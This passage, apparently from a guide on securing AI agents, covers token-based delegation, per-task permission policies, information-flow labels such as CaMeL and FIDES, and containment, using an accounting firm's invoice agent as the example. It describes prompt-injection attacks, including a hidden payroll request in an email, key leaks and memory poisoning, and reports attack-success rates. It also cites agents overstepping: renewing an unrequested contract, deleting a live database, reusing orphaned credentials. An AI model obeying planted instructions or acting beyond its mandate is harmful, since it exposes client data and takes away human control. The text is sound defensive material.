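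### How delegation works, step by step

Delegation usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing their password. Most people have used it when allowing an app to see their calendar. It is also the main way to authorise agents in the Model Context Protocol, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence.

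Suppose the accounting firm wants its agent to file invoices for the bookkeeper.

1. The agent's software sends the bookkeeper's browser to an authorisation server, the system that checks logins and issues permissions. The request lists the access the agent wants.
2. The bookkeeper logs in to that server, reads the request and agrees or refuses. The agent never sees the password. In many organisations an administrator can give consent for all staff.
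3. If the bookkeeper agrees, the server returns a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, a short piece of signed data that works like a ticket.
4. The software attaches the token to each request it makes to the file store. The file store checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the request.

All of this happens in ordinary software, and the model doesn't need to see the token at any point.

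The bookkeeper won't be at the screen when the flour supplier's email arrives at night, so the consent has to last longer than one session. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists lasting authority for work done while the user is away as a separate use case. OAuth can handle it with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent's software keeps and uses to request new access tokens.

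For each invoice, the software can then ask for a token that covers only that job, using *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard usually called RFC 8693. The software sends the authorisation server one token that represents the bookkeeper and another that represents the agent. If the server's rules allow this agent to act for this bookkeeper, the server issues a new token that identifies both. For the bakery's invoice, the new token might contain the following.

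| Content | Name of the field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| User | `sub` (subject) | The bookkeeper |
| Agent | `act` (actor) | The invoice agent |
| Permitted action | `scope` | Read and add files in the bakery's folder |
| Intended service | `aud` (audience) | The firm's file store |
| Expiry | `exp` | 10:10, for a token issued at 10:00 |

Because of the audience field, the ledger should reject this token even if someone steals it and presents it there. The actor field shows that the agent took the action on the bookkeeper's behalf, but it is optional. If the agent's software sends only the bookkeeper's token, the server may return one that identifies only the bookkeeper. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, as distinct from delegation, and it leaves the file store unable to tell the agent from the bookkeeper. A vendor's product can therefore support token exchange and still produce logs no better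 than those of a borrowed login. A buyer should ask to see a log entry for an action the agent took, and check that it names both the agent and the person it acted for.

The permitted action can also be broader than the table suggests, because many services offer only coarse permissions, such as reading every file the user can read. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request access to something as narrow as one folder, but both the authorisation server and the file store have to support it.

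If the invoice agent hands part of the job to a payments agent, the token can record the whole chain, with the payments agent as the current actor and the invoice agent listed inside that entry as the previous one. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request considers only the user and the current actor. The list of earlier actors therefore helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't reduce anyone's authority. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original limits along the chain, so that each agent passes on no more authority than it received.

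### What a stolen key is worth

Many agents have no identity of their own. NIST describes people setting up agents with long-lived API keys because this is often the fastest way to get started. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to another company's service. It usually gives access to everything the service offers, and anyone who has it can use it.

Suppose the accounting firm's file store accepts a key that the firm replaces every 90 days. Unless someone notices the theft and replaces the key early, a thief who copies it on the first day can use it for up to 90 days, and one who copies it halfway through can use it for 45. Now suppose the firm instead issues a 10-minute token for each job. A thief who steals one token can use it for at most 10 minutes. If the firm runs 50 jobs a day, its tokens are valid for at most 500 minutes a day in total, and a thief would have to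 steal all 50 to get that much access.

A thief downloading 20 files a second could still take all 12,000 in ten minutes if the token allowed it. A short-lived token therefore also needs narrow permissions, and how narrow depends on the task.

Short-lived tokens also make it quicker to cut off an agent. Services often check a token's signature themselves, without asking the authorisation server each time, so a token may keep working after an administrator has withdrawn the agent's access. This leftover access ends within 10 minutes if every token lasts 10 minutes, but it could last for months if tokens last 90 days.

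The calculation leaves out the refresh token. An attacker who steals it, along with any secret the software uses to identify itself, can keep requesting new access tokens until the firm revokes the grant. Short expiry times achieve very little unless the firm protects both as carefully as a password.

An ordinary token is a bearer token, which means anyone who has it can use it. NIST recommends a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also requires the caller to prove that it holds a particular private key. A token copied from a log is then useless by itself. The protection fails if the thief controls the machine that holds the key, because the thief can make requests from that machine.

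An agent can still get a password despite these precautions. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information during a task. A tool could use it to ask for a login, and the agent could then impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way. Staff should know that a properly connected agent has no reason to ask for a password in a chat.

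### What OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM add

OAuth tokens show what a program may do, but they were not designed to prove to an application who has logged in. OpenID Connect adds an identity token for that purpose. In the firm's case, this token would let the agent's software confirm that the person giving consent is the bookkeeper.

The authorisation server must also verify that the program asking for a token is the invoice agent and not a copy on a stranger's computer. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running programs cryptographic identities. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks each program before issuing its identity. The program can then prove what it is without keeping a permanent password in a file. SPIFFE suits organisations that run many programs on their own servers. An accounting firm with one agent is unlikely to install it, but may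 benefit if the vendor that hosts the agent uses SPIFFE or something similar.

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, creates, updates and removes accounts across different services. It does not check logins or grant permissions. It is most clearly useful when an agent is retired, because the agent may have accounts in the mail system, the file store and the ledger, and somebody could easily forget to remove one.

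### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Offices that use Microsoft 365 already have a directory of staff accounts, called Entra. Entra Agent ID adds agents to that directory as a separate kind of account. According to Microsoft's documentation from late 2025, when the product was in preview, a developer registers a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent, and creates individual agent identities from it. The agents have no passwords. The software that runs them uses credentials held by the blueprint to obtain tokens.

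An agent in this system can act for a signed-in user, within the permissions that the user or an administrator has delegated. It can also act on its own, with permissions granted directly to it. The accounting firm would have to choose between these for each job. The agent could file the bakery's invoice with permissions delegated by the bookkeeper, but a nightly check for missing invoices might not belong to any one employee, so the agent could run it with its own permissions. For work that requires a mailbox, an administrator can attach a user account to the agent.

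Administrators can apply one access policy to every agent made from the same blueprint, which is useful if a product turns out to be faulty. But the blueprint's credentials are an attractive target, because a thief who obtained them could request tokens for all of those agents. A directory entry also doesn't narrow an agent's permissions by itself. If an administrator approves an agent's request to read all mailboxes, the agent can read all of them, even though it is listed in the directory.

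### Owner, review and retirement

Microsoft's documentation also calls for each agent to have a sponsor, a person who answers for its purpose and decides whether it still needs access. A separate owner handles technical upkeep. If the sponsor leaves the organisation, the sponsor's manager takes over the role. This addresses a common problem, where nobody dares to delete an account because the only person who knew what it was for has left.

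The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with the agents that are running. A running agent that isn't on the register may be an intruder or an employee's experiment. A registered agent that hasn't run for months probably has access it no longer needs.

At the accounting firm, the bookkeeper could be the sponsor, and the office manager could add the agent to the one-page record that already covers the firm's PCs. The entry would list the agent's purpose, its sponsor, the employees it may act for, the services where it has an account, and the date its access ends unless someone renews it. An end date is safer than a reminder because the agent loses its access if everyone forgets about it.

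Suppose the bookkeeper resigns. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's login, closing that account would stop the invoices, so the firm may be tempted to keep a former employee's account open. If the agent has its own identity, the firm can close the account and withdraw the access the bookkeeper granted the agent, and the bookkeeper's successor can then give consent in their own name.

To retire the agent, the firm should first revoke its grants and refresh tokens so that it can't obtain new access tokens. The firm can then delete the agent's account in each service, along with any keys, and test that the old credentials no longer work. Leftover keys are a risk even if no outsider finds them. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may discover orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, so the firm's next agent could find and use a key left behind by this one.

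### NIST's project and its open questions

In a concept paper published on February 5, 2026, Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. They plan to produce a practice guide with example set-ups built from commercial products. Most of the paper's opening pages are questions to the public, and several concern problems that the standards above don't solve.

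One question is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A fixed identity makes it easier to follow what an agent has done over months, while a temporary one leaves less to steal. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that responded to the paper, wants each identity tied to particular hardware, software and an owning organisation, so that someone can be held accountable. An agent can be traceable and still leave less to steal if it uses a lasting identity to obtain short-lived tokens, as in the invoice example, but this is less simple for agents that create other agents for a few minutes at a time.

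The paper also raises the question of how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can list its permissions in advance. An agent asked to "sort out the bakery's year-end" may or may not need the bank statements. If the firm grants everything the agent might need, the agent gets too much access, but if the firm grants only the obvious minimum, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more.

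An agent can also expose confidential information when it combines files. Suppose the bakery's landlord is also a client of the accounting firm. An employee with access to both clients' files asks the agent to forecast the landlord's rental income, and the answer reveals that the bakery plans to move out. The agent was allowed to open every file it used, but the landlord has no right to the result. Tokens can't prevent this, because they control which files the agent can open, not how it combines them.

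The project covers agents that an organisation runs itself and, for now, excludes those from untrusted outside sources. Consumer agents are harder still, because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer if they share a login. According to NIST, the FIDO standards group is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

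NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's description of a November 10 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). It drew on them for its August post, which argues that most of the bad practice is decades old and that organisations should put their existing identity systems in order before they add agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, and are aimed at US agencies and cloud providers. A second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on October 27.

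The centre has also opened an online hub with a summary of the comments, and NCCoE accepts further feedback on a rolling basis through its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned. For now, a small office has to rely on its vendors' documentation.

People who work on these standards disagree about how ready they are. NIST wrote in its August post that the essentials, such as narrow tokens that work for only one service, are available today. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, told NIST in response to a separate request that this infrastructure "is still maturing in its use and deployment" and that users and agents expect finer control than it provides. Both can be right, since a standard may be finished years before an ordinary ledger program supports it. If the firm's ledger can't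 accept delegated tokens, the next best choice is a separate account with limited rights, although the log will then show the agent but not the employee it acted for.

### A manipulated agent with a valid token

Suppose the firm has done all of this, and the flour supplier's email contains a hidden request for the bakery's payroll file. The agent's software obtains a token for the bakery's folder, as it would for any of the bakery's invoices. If the model follows the hidden request, no one has to steal a token or impersonate anyone. The file store hands over the payroll file because it receives a valid token, within the 10-minute limit, from the right agent acting for the right bookkeeper.

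The agent's identity still limits the damage. The token doesn't open the other 299 clients' folders, and the log shows that the invoice agent read the payroll file while it was processing the supplier's email. If the agent had used the bookkeeper's login, the log would have shown only that the bookkeeper opened a payroll file, which bookkeepers often do.

Readers of NIST's August post raised this objection in the comments. One wrote that even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid, the organisation can still lose track of whether the agent is doing what the user intended. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Booth and colleagues had already listed as open questions how to prevent prompt injection and how to reduce the harm once it has happened. In the bakery's case, the token would have had to exclude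 the payroll file, or something would have had to stop the agent from sending the file to the supplier.

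## Limiting what the agent may do in each task

A token that covers the bakery's whole folder is still too broad, because filing the bakery's invoice doesn't require payroll records. To narrow it, a person or a program has to work out what the job requires before the agent starts.

Limiting permissions is easier for an ordinary program than for an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the developer of an Android app picks its permissions from a fixed list, whereas an agent's user describes each task in ordinary language and may change it while the agent is working.

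OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, so the payment could pass every check. But renewing it means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

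### Permissions for a role, a tool or a task

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a fixed role. The role has to cover every job the agent might do, so it is too broad for any one of them. The accounting firm's agent works for 300 clients, so its role gives it access to 300 folders, though each invoice concerns only one. The agent loses little usefulness under a fixed role, because it has to stop only when a job falls outside that role. When that happens, someone is likely to widen the role, and the agent keeps the extra access for all its later jobs.

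An owner can also allow, block or require approval for each tool, but a tool that is harmless in one task can be dangerous in another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how it let one network-testing command run without approval, and how instructions planted in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys. OpenAI adds that two tools that are acceptable separately can leak data together if one reads confidential records and the other sends messages. A read-only connector may also gain the ability to write in its next update.

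Limits on tools still help. Researchers often test them with AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and general office work, in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time against AgentDojo's built-in defence alone, and 3.1% when software filtered the agent's tool calls.

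The narrowest option is to issue permissions for each task and check them at every call. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes how Progent, a research system from 2025, has a model write a policy from the user's request. The policy names the tools the agent may use and limits what the agent may pass to them. For the bakery's invoice, it might let the agent add a file only to the bakery's folder. Ordinary software then compares every call with the policy. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the software also checks changes to the policy, so permissions can shrink during a task but can't grow without approval.

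Agents complete fewer ordinary tasks under these systems. In a comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), agents using Progent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and Progent let through at least 20 of 629 attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that a similar system, which checks delegated permissions at each call, reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points. To test the system's security independently of the model's resistance, the researchers inserted the harmful tool call themselves, as if an attacker had already fooled the model. The system stopped all but 18 of 609 attempts. Four of the 18 got through because the policy had no rule against that combination of actions.

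### Two rules of thumb

Most offices can't install a research system, but they can check which abilities an agent combines. The "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send data out makes an assistant for the whole device risky, and the same risk applies to any agent that has all three. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised users never to combine them. Vendors who found such leaks in their own products usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. No vendor can do this for a user who connects tools from different makers, and a single GitHub connector supplied all three abilities. Willison also distrusted products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he called a failing grade in web security.

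Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of the following in one session:

- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all of them shouldn't work unsupervised. Meta describes a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to its user's private details, so it needs confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms should run in an isolated browser without the user's logins. An agent's abilities may also change during a session. It could research a question on the internet and then open internal systems, provided its outside connection is permanently cut off beforehand.

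The accounting firm's agent breaks both rules because it reads strangers' mail, opens client files and sends email. If the firm has it save emails as drafts instead of sending them, it no longer has Willison's combination. But it can still post to the ledger, and a false account number from an email could lead to a payment to a criminal. Willison's rule is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover this risk. Under Meta's rule, a ledger entry counts as a change, so the agent still has all three abilities and a person has to supervise its entries.

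The firm might try to avoid that supervision by splitting the job. One session, without access to client files, would read the email and fill in a form with the supplier, the amount and the date. A second session would use the form to update the ledger. This helps only if the form can't carry instructions, because otherwise the second session is reading the stranger's text too.

Some failures happen even when an agent satisfies both rules. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database with no attacker involved, and Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Even an agent that reads mail only from known suppliers may receive untrustworthy input, because a criminal may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. Meta's rule also applies only within a session. A note planted in the agent's memory can resurface in a later session that seems to use only the firm's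 own data, so the owner has to remember that the note came from outside.

An agent that changes nothing can still do harm through its answers, for example by repeating a false figure to a bookkeeper who acts on it. Also, under both rules an agent either has access to private data or doesn't, so one that can open 40 files counts the same as one that can open 12,000.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

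Limiting an agent's access does not control what it does with the data it is allowed to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven attacks by the security principles that failed in each. One of these principles is information flow, which fails when data reaches a place it should not.

| Attack | Least privilege failed | Information flow failed | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data leaked | Yes | Yes | Some requests went unchecked |
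| Devin: files exposed to the internet | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| ChatGPT: instructions planted in memory | No | Yes | Outsiders could alter a trusted component |
| Amp: commands run on the user's machine | No | Yes | Outsiders could alter a trusted component |
| DeepSeek: account taken over | No | Yes | Some requests went unchecked |
| Command-line tools: terminal hijacked | No | Yes | Some requests went unchecked |
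| ChatGPT Operator: prompt injection | No | Yes | Design made no allowance for human error |
| Devin: secrets leaked | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Cursor: credentials leaked | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Claude Code: keys leaked | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Computer-use agents: commands taken from a web page | Yes | Yes | Design made no allowance for human error |

Information flow failed in all eleven cases, and least privilege failed in six. The count for least privilege could be seven, since the paper's discussion of the ChatGPT memory attack also lists excess access as a cause.

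The sample is small and far from random. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, who found the ChatGPT flaw, and his site is among the paper's listed affiliations. The "information flow" category is also broad, covering both secrets that leave a system and web page text that ends up as a command. The table therefore can't show how common each failure is among agents in general, though it does show that several of these attacks would probably have worked even if the agent had had less access.

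### How labels block an action

Information flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and stops it from going where the labels forbid. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works for agents. Each piece of data carries one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted, and another that lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result.

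Suppose the firm and the bakery may read the payroll file, while the firm, the bakery and the flour supplier may read the invoice. An email based on both has these permitted readers:

{firm, bakery} ∩ {firm, bakery, supplier} = {firm, bakery}

The supplier isn't in the result, so the software blocks the email to them, regardless of how their message was worded or whether it deceived the model.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, two policies cover most cases. The first allows an action with consequences only if trusted data alone led to it. The second lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A tool that sends data has to satisfy just one of these policies, so a bookkeeper can still tell the agent to send a file to someone new.

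In an ordinary agent, though, labels soon become useless. Nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input influenced which parts of its answer, so the software has to assume that every part of the input influenced the whole answer. Once the model has read a stranger's email, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, and the agent can't take any action with consequences.

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a planning model that never reads untrusted data directly and a reading model that never calls tools. With such a design, the firm's invoice job would go as follows.

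1. The bookkeeper writes a standing request to file each invoice and post it to the client's ledger. The planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the supplier's email. It writes a short program that opens the attachment, finds the supplier, date and amount, saves the file and posts the entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever each tool returns in variables, whose contents the planning model can't see.
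3. When the program needs a detail from the invoice, the interpreter gives the invoice to the reading model, which returns only a value, such as the amount. A hidden instruction can make it return the wrong amount but can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and passes the labels on to anything the program makes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with that tool's policy and refuses the call if they don't fit.

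To use CaMeL, the firm would first have to rearrange its agent, because the supplier's email currently appears in the place of the user's request. CaMeL would treat the email as data from the start. A request in the email for the payroll file would then have no effect, because the program has no step that opens that file. CaMeL would also treat a new account number in the email as untrusted, so a tool that changes suppliers' bank details could refuse it.

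Separating the two models stops many attacks even without labels. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that a sensible program for the task would never use. In the other 47, the program could plausibly include everything the attacker needed, so the defence had to check the data as well.

Microsoft's FIDES, another 2025 design, is more flexible (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Its planning model chooses one step at a time, and FIDES hides a tool's result from that model only if the result's labels would restrict what the agent can do next. The planning model can look at hidden data when it has to, but the restrictions then apply to its later actions. Software can also force the reading model's answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no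 to "Is this an invoice?", which leaves little room for an instruction. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but without policy checks, attacks got through every design the researchers tested, including FIDES.

### What the labels cost

The check that stops a false account number also stops legitimate work. A strict policy would keep the agent from posting the amount on a genuine invoice, because that amount also comes from an outsider. *SPA* (2026) measured this effect in a later system that also plans before it reads. The agent got as far as running its plan in about 81% of attempts without labels, but in only about 37% with them. A label check stopped about 53% of the attempts with labels, usually because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted data.

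*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its published results, against 84% for an agent with no defence. Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reran it on the messaging tasks with newer models.

| System and tasks | Model | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
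|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 runs (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| CaMeL, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 runs (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| CaMeL, messaging | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 tasks (81%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| CaMeL, messaging | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 tasks (76%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| SPA, all four groups of tasks | Not listed here | 53% | 29% |

*SecureClaw* similarly found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The other groups had to adapt CaMeL to their own test set-ups, which may explain part of the gap from 77%. Those adaptations don't explain the falls in the table, where the two columns differ mainly in whether the checks were on. The falls were no smaller for newer models than for older ones, which suggests that the policies are the obstacle and better planning alone won't remove it.

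In return, the labels removed the last few successful attacks. In the completed CaMeL runs that Garby and colleagues report, combined across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs without the labels and in none of 588 with them. For SPA, labels removed four successes in 949 attacks. AgentDojo may understate this gain, which looks small compared with the loss of half the useful work. Its attacks are older than CaMeL, so nobody designed them to exploit an agent that separates its models but leaves the labels off. Attackers who studied such an agent would concentrate on false data, which only the labels stop.

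Kolluri and colleagues object to how these tests measure usefulness. The tests require the protected agent to finish tasks alone, but compare it with an unprotected agent that no real business would let work alone. A coding assistant, for example, normally waits for approval before it changes anything, and labels can show which of those approvals are unnecessary. This is a good argument where staff already approve every action, but a weaker one where the agent is meant to work unattended.

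### Attempts to recover the lost work

Several systems from 2026 try to keep the security while giving up less usefulness. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, shows the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can choose a plan they allow. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This would be risky for the accounting firm, because a bookkeeper who vouches for an invoice also vouches for any instructions hidden in it.

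Another approach is to loosen the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compared FIDES's label policy with one based on where data came from. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the label policy and 62.5% under the other, while successful attacks rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%. *APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works at the software company Archestra, describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue instead of abandoning the task. The system completed between 64% and 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These figures can't be compared directly with AgentDojo's because the tasks came from other tests, including one built around business workflows.

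Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's enforcement. Its labels could miss a secret that a program reveals by skipping a step, and the loop for retrying failed programs was outside the part that tracks labels. Their system has a computer-checked proof that its labels hold. The planning model can mark particular outside data as acceptable, but only while it writes the program, before any outsider can influence it. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of runs on the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

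Both successful attacks involved the same case. The user had asked the agent to read a bill and pay it as instructed there, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Labels could not distinguish the false bill from a real one, because the user had told the agent to trust whatever the file contained. Garby and colleagues note that three other research groups found much the same limit. This limit is serious for accountants, because most of their work involves acting on documents from outsiders.

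Agents that work through a screen, as Copilot Actions does, are harder to protect in this way. A policy can refer to a clearly defined action such as "send email", but a click at some point on the screen could do anything. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a plan with branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could still lead the agent down a branch the attacker preferred.

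CaMeL also requires more work from tool developers. The planning model writes its program before it sees any results, so each tool's description has to state the exact form of its output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, had to add these details to every tool in its tests. A buyer is unlikely to do this work, but can ask a vendor whether the model that chooses the agent's actions also reads outside material, and what software checks its choices.

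### Turning a request into a policy

All these systems enforce a policy that someone has to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats turning an ordinary request into a correct policy as an open research problem. A correct policy would allow and refuse exactly what the request implies, in every situation that could arise. But a request such as "send the auditor what she needs, but nothing sensitive" doesn't settle whether the agent may send her a client's bank statements.

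The paper divides the problem into three parts. First, words such as "sensitive" need a fixed meaning that software can apply. Second, there must be a reliable way to check that a policy matches the request. Third, the translation from request to policy needs a known limit on its errors, even when the task changes partway through. Current systems mostly ask a language model to write the policy, with no guarantee that it is right. If the model writes the policy before the agent reads anything from outside, as in Progent, an attacker can't influence the policy, but the model can still misunderstand the user.

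*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such policies into the operating system. Before an agent starts, it would submit a manifest, a structured declaration of what the task needs. It would list the documents the agent may read, the places it may write to, the internet addresses it may contact and the tools it may use. It would also specify which data may go where and which actions a person must confirm. The system would then create an environment with only those abilities. If the manifest didn't mention the internet, the agent would have no function for reaching it, so an attacker couldn't misuse one.

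The design is attractive because forgetting to grant a permission would stop a job rather than expose data, as forgetting a restriction does in most current systems. But AgenticOS is a concept, with no measurements of security, speed or completed tasks, and existing programs couldn't run inside it unchanged. It also assumes that manifests come from a trustworthy source, so it doesn't solve the hardest part, which is ensuring that they do. If the firm's model wrote a manifest after reading the supplier's email, a hidden instruction in the email could make it include the payroll file. Zhao and colleagues also discuss "intent drift", in which an agent declares one purpose and pursues another. They concede that no analysis can rule this out for every program, and rely on restricted programming languages, monitoring and human confirmation to reduce it.

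The translation problem is hardest for jobs that are new each time. The firm's invoice job, by contrast, runs 50 times a day with only the client and the invoice changing, so a person can write one policy for it, test it, and let software fill in the client's name.

### A policy for one invoice

If each job can reach only one client's 40 files, a successful attack exposes 1/300 of the firm's 12,000 files. Suppose again that attackers send 100 well-made emails a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is 9.5%, so if any success exposes every file, the expected loss is about 1,140 files a year. A model ten times as resistant would reduce that to about 120. Keeping the original model but limiting each job to 40 files would reduce it to 100 × 0.001 × 40, or 4 files.

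An attacker who wants the bakery's payroll would still find it among those 40 files, so the policy should also divide the folder. In plain words, the policy could read as follows.

1. Each job is for one client. Every client has its own address for invoices, and the mail software identifies the client from the address that received the message. The model can't change this.
2. The agent may read the message, its attachments, the client's list of suppliers and the numbers of the invoices already on file. It may not open payroll records, bank statements or anything that belongs to another client.
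3. The agent may add one file to the client's invoice folder. It may not overwrite, rename or delete files.
4. The agent may post one unpaid entry to the client's ledger, for a supplier already on the list and an amount below the bookkeeper's limit. It may not add suppliers, change bank details or make payments.
5. The agent may save one draft reply to the supplier's address on the list, without attachments. It may not send email.
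6. The agent may not write to its long-term memory.
7. These permissions end when the job does, and after ten minutes at the latest.
8. If the job needs anything else, the agent stops and leaves it to the bookkeeper.

The mail system, file store and ledger have to enforce these rules themselves, because the agent could ignore rules that are only written in its prompt. If the firm's ledger can't restrict entries by supplier or amount, the firm needs a small program between the agent and the ledger to enforce those limits.

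Under these rules, a hidden request for the payroll file fails because the agent can't open the file, and a new account number can't get into the supplier's record. The policy allows an untrusted amount into the ledger, which a strict label check would refuse, but only for one kind of entry and under conditions that software can check. If 5 of the day's 50 invoices come from new suppliers or exceed the limit, the bookkeeper handles those 5 and the agent does the other 45.

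A forged invoice would get through if it named a real supplier and a believable amount. Software can confirm that the bakery buys flour from this supplier, but not that the flour on the invoice arrived. Because the entry is marked unpaid, someone at the bakery or the firm could still notice the forgery before any money is paid.

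## Containing an agent that has been taken over

The mail system, file store and ledger can enforce the firm's policy on their own data, but they don't control the computer that runs the agent. Suppose the agent runs on a bookkeeper's PC, where the Documents folder holds 1,200 working copies of client files. An agent following a planted instruction can't get payroll records out of the file store, but it might get them from these copies. It might also reach passwords saved in the browser, or the file that contains its own instructions.

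Containment starts from the assumption that an attacker controls the model and chooses every request it makes, so any protection has to come from outside the model.

### The model as an untrusted user

Operating system designers have long made the same assumption about people. They can't know whether a user is careless, dishonest or under someone else's influence, so the system has to protect its other users regardless. Its central program, the kernel, controls the disk, memory and network. Other programs can use these only through system calls, which are requests that the kernel grants or refuses. Pirch and colleagues match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system.

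| In an agent | In an operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Makes requests, and may be hostile |
| Runtime | Kernel | Grants or refuses requests and carries them out |
| Tools | System calls | The requests that are possible |
| Skills | Programs | Combine requests to do a job |
| Text in front of the model | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk | Lasting storage |
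| Gateway | Network connection | Contact with the outside |
| Timers | Scheduler | Starts work at set times |

The checks on an agent should be somewhere the model can't change them, just as an operating system keeps the kernel's rules out of users' reach. In many agents the runtime has no such protection, so an attacker who controls the model may be able to change the code or settings that are supposed to restrain it.

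In testing OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, the researchers assumed an attacker who can send the agent messages, or supply a skill, file or web page that it uses. This attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but can't log in to the computer. The study didn't cover break-ins through the control page, so an exposed page is an additional risk. Before each attempt, the researchers restored a clean virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. They judged success by monitoring the system, for example the files it wrote, because an agent's own account may be wrong.

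| Agent | Main protections during the tests | What the attacks still got past |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Basic policy checks and a settings audit | Every protection tested |
| IronClaw | Small sandboxes for tools it calls directly, a list of web addresses those tools may use, four broad permissions | Separation of users, protection of settings and logs, limits on web addresses and messages |
| Nanobot | A core program of under 6,000 lines, and a sandbox that the researchers switched on | Control over new code, secrecy of users' conversations, separation of skills and memory, limits on web addresses and messages |
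| NemoClaw | A sandbox around the whole agent, a network filter, settings the agent can't change, credentials kept elsewhere | Control over new code, separation of users, skills and memory, secrecy of the built-in instructions, limits on messages, protection of logs |

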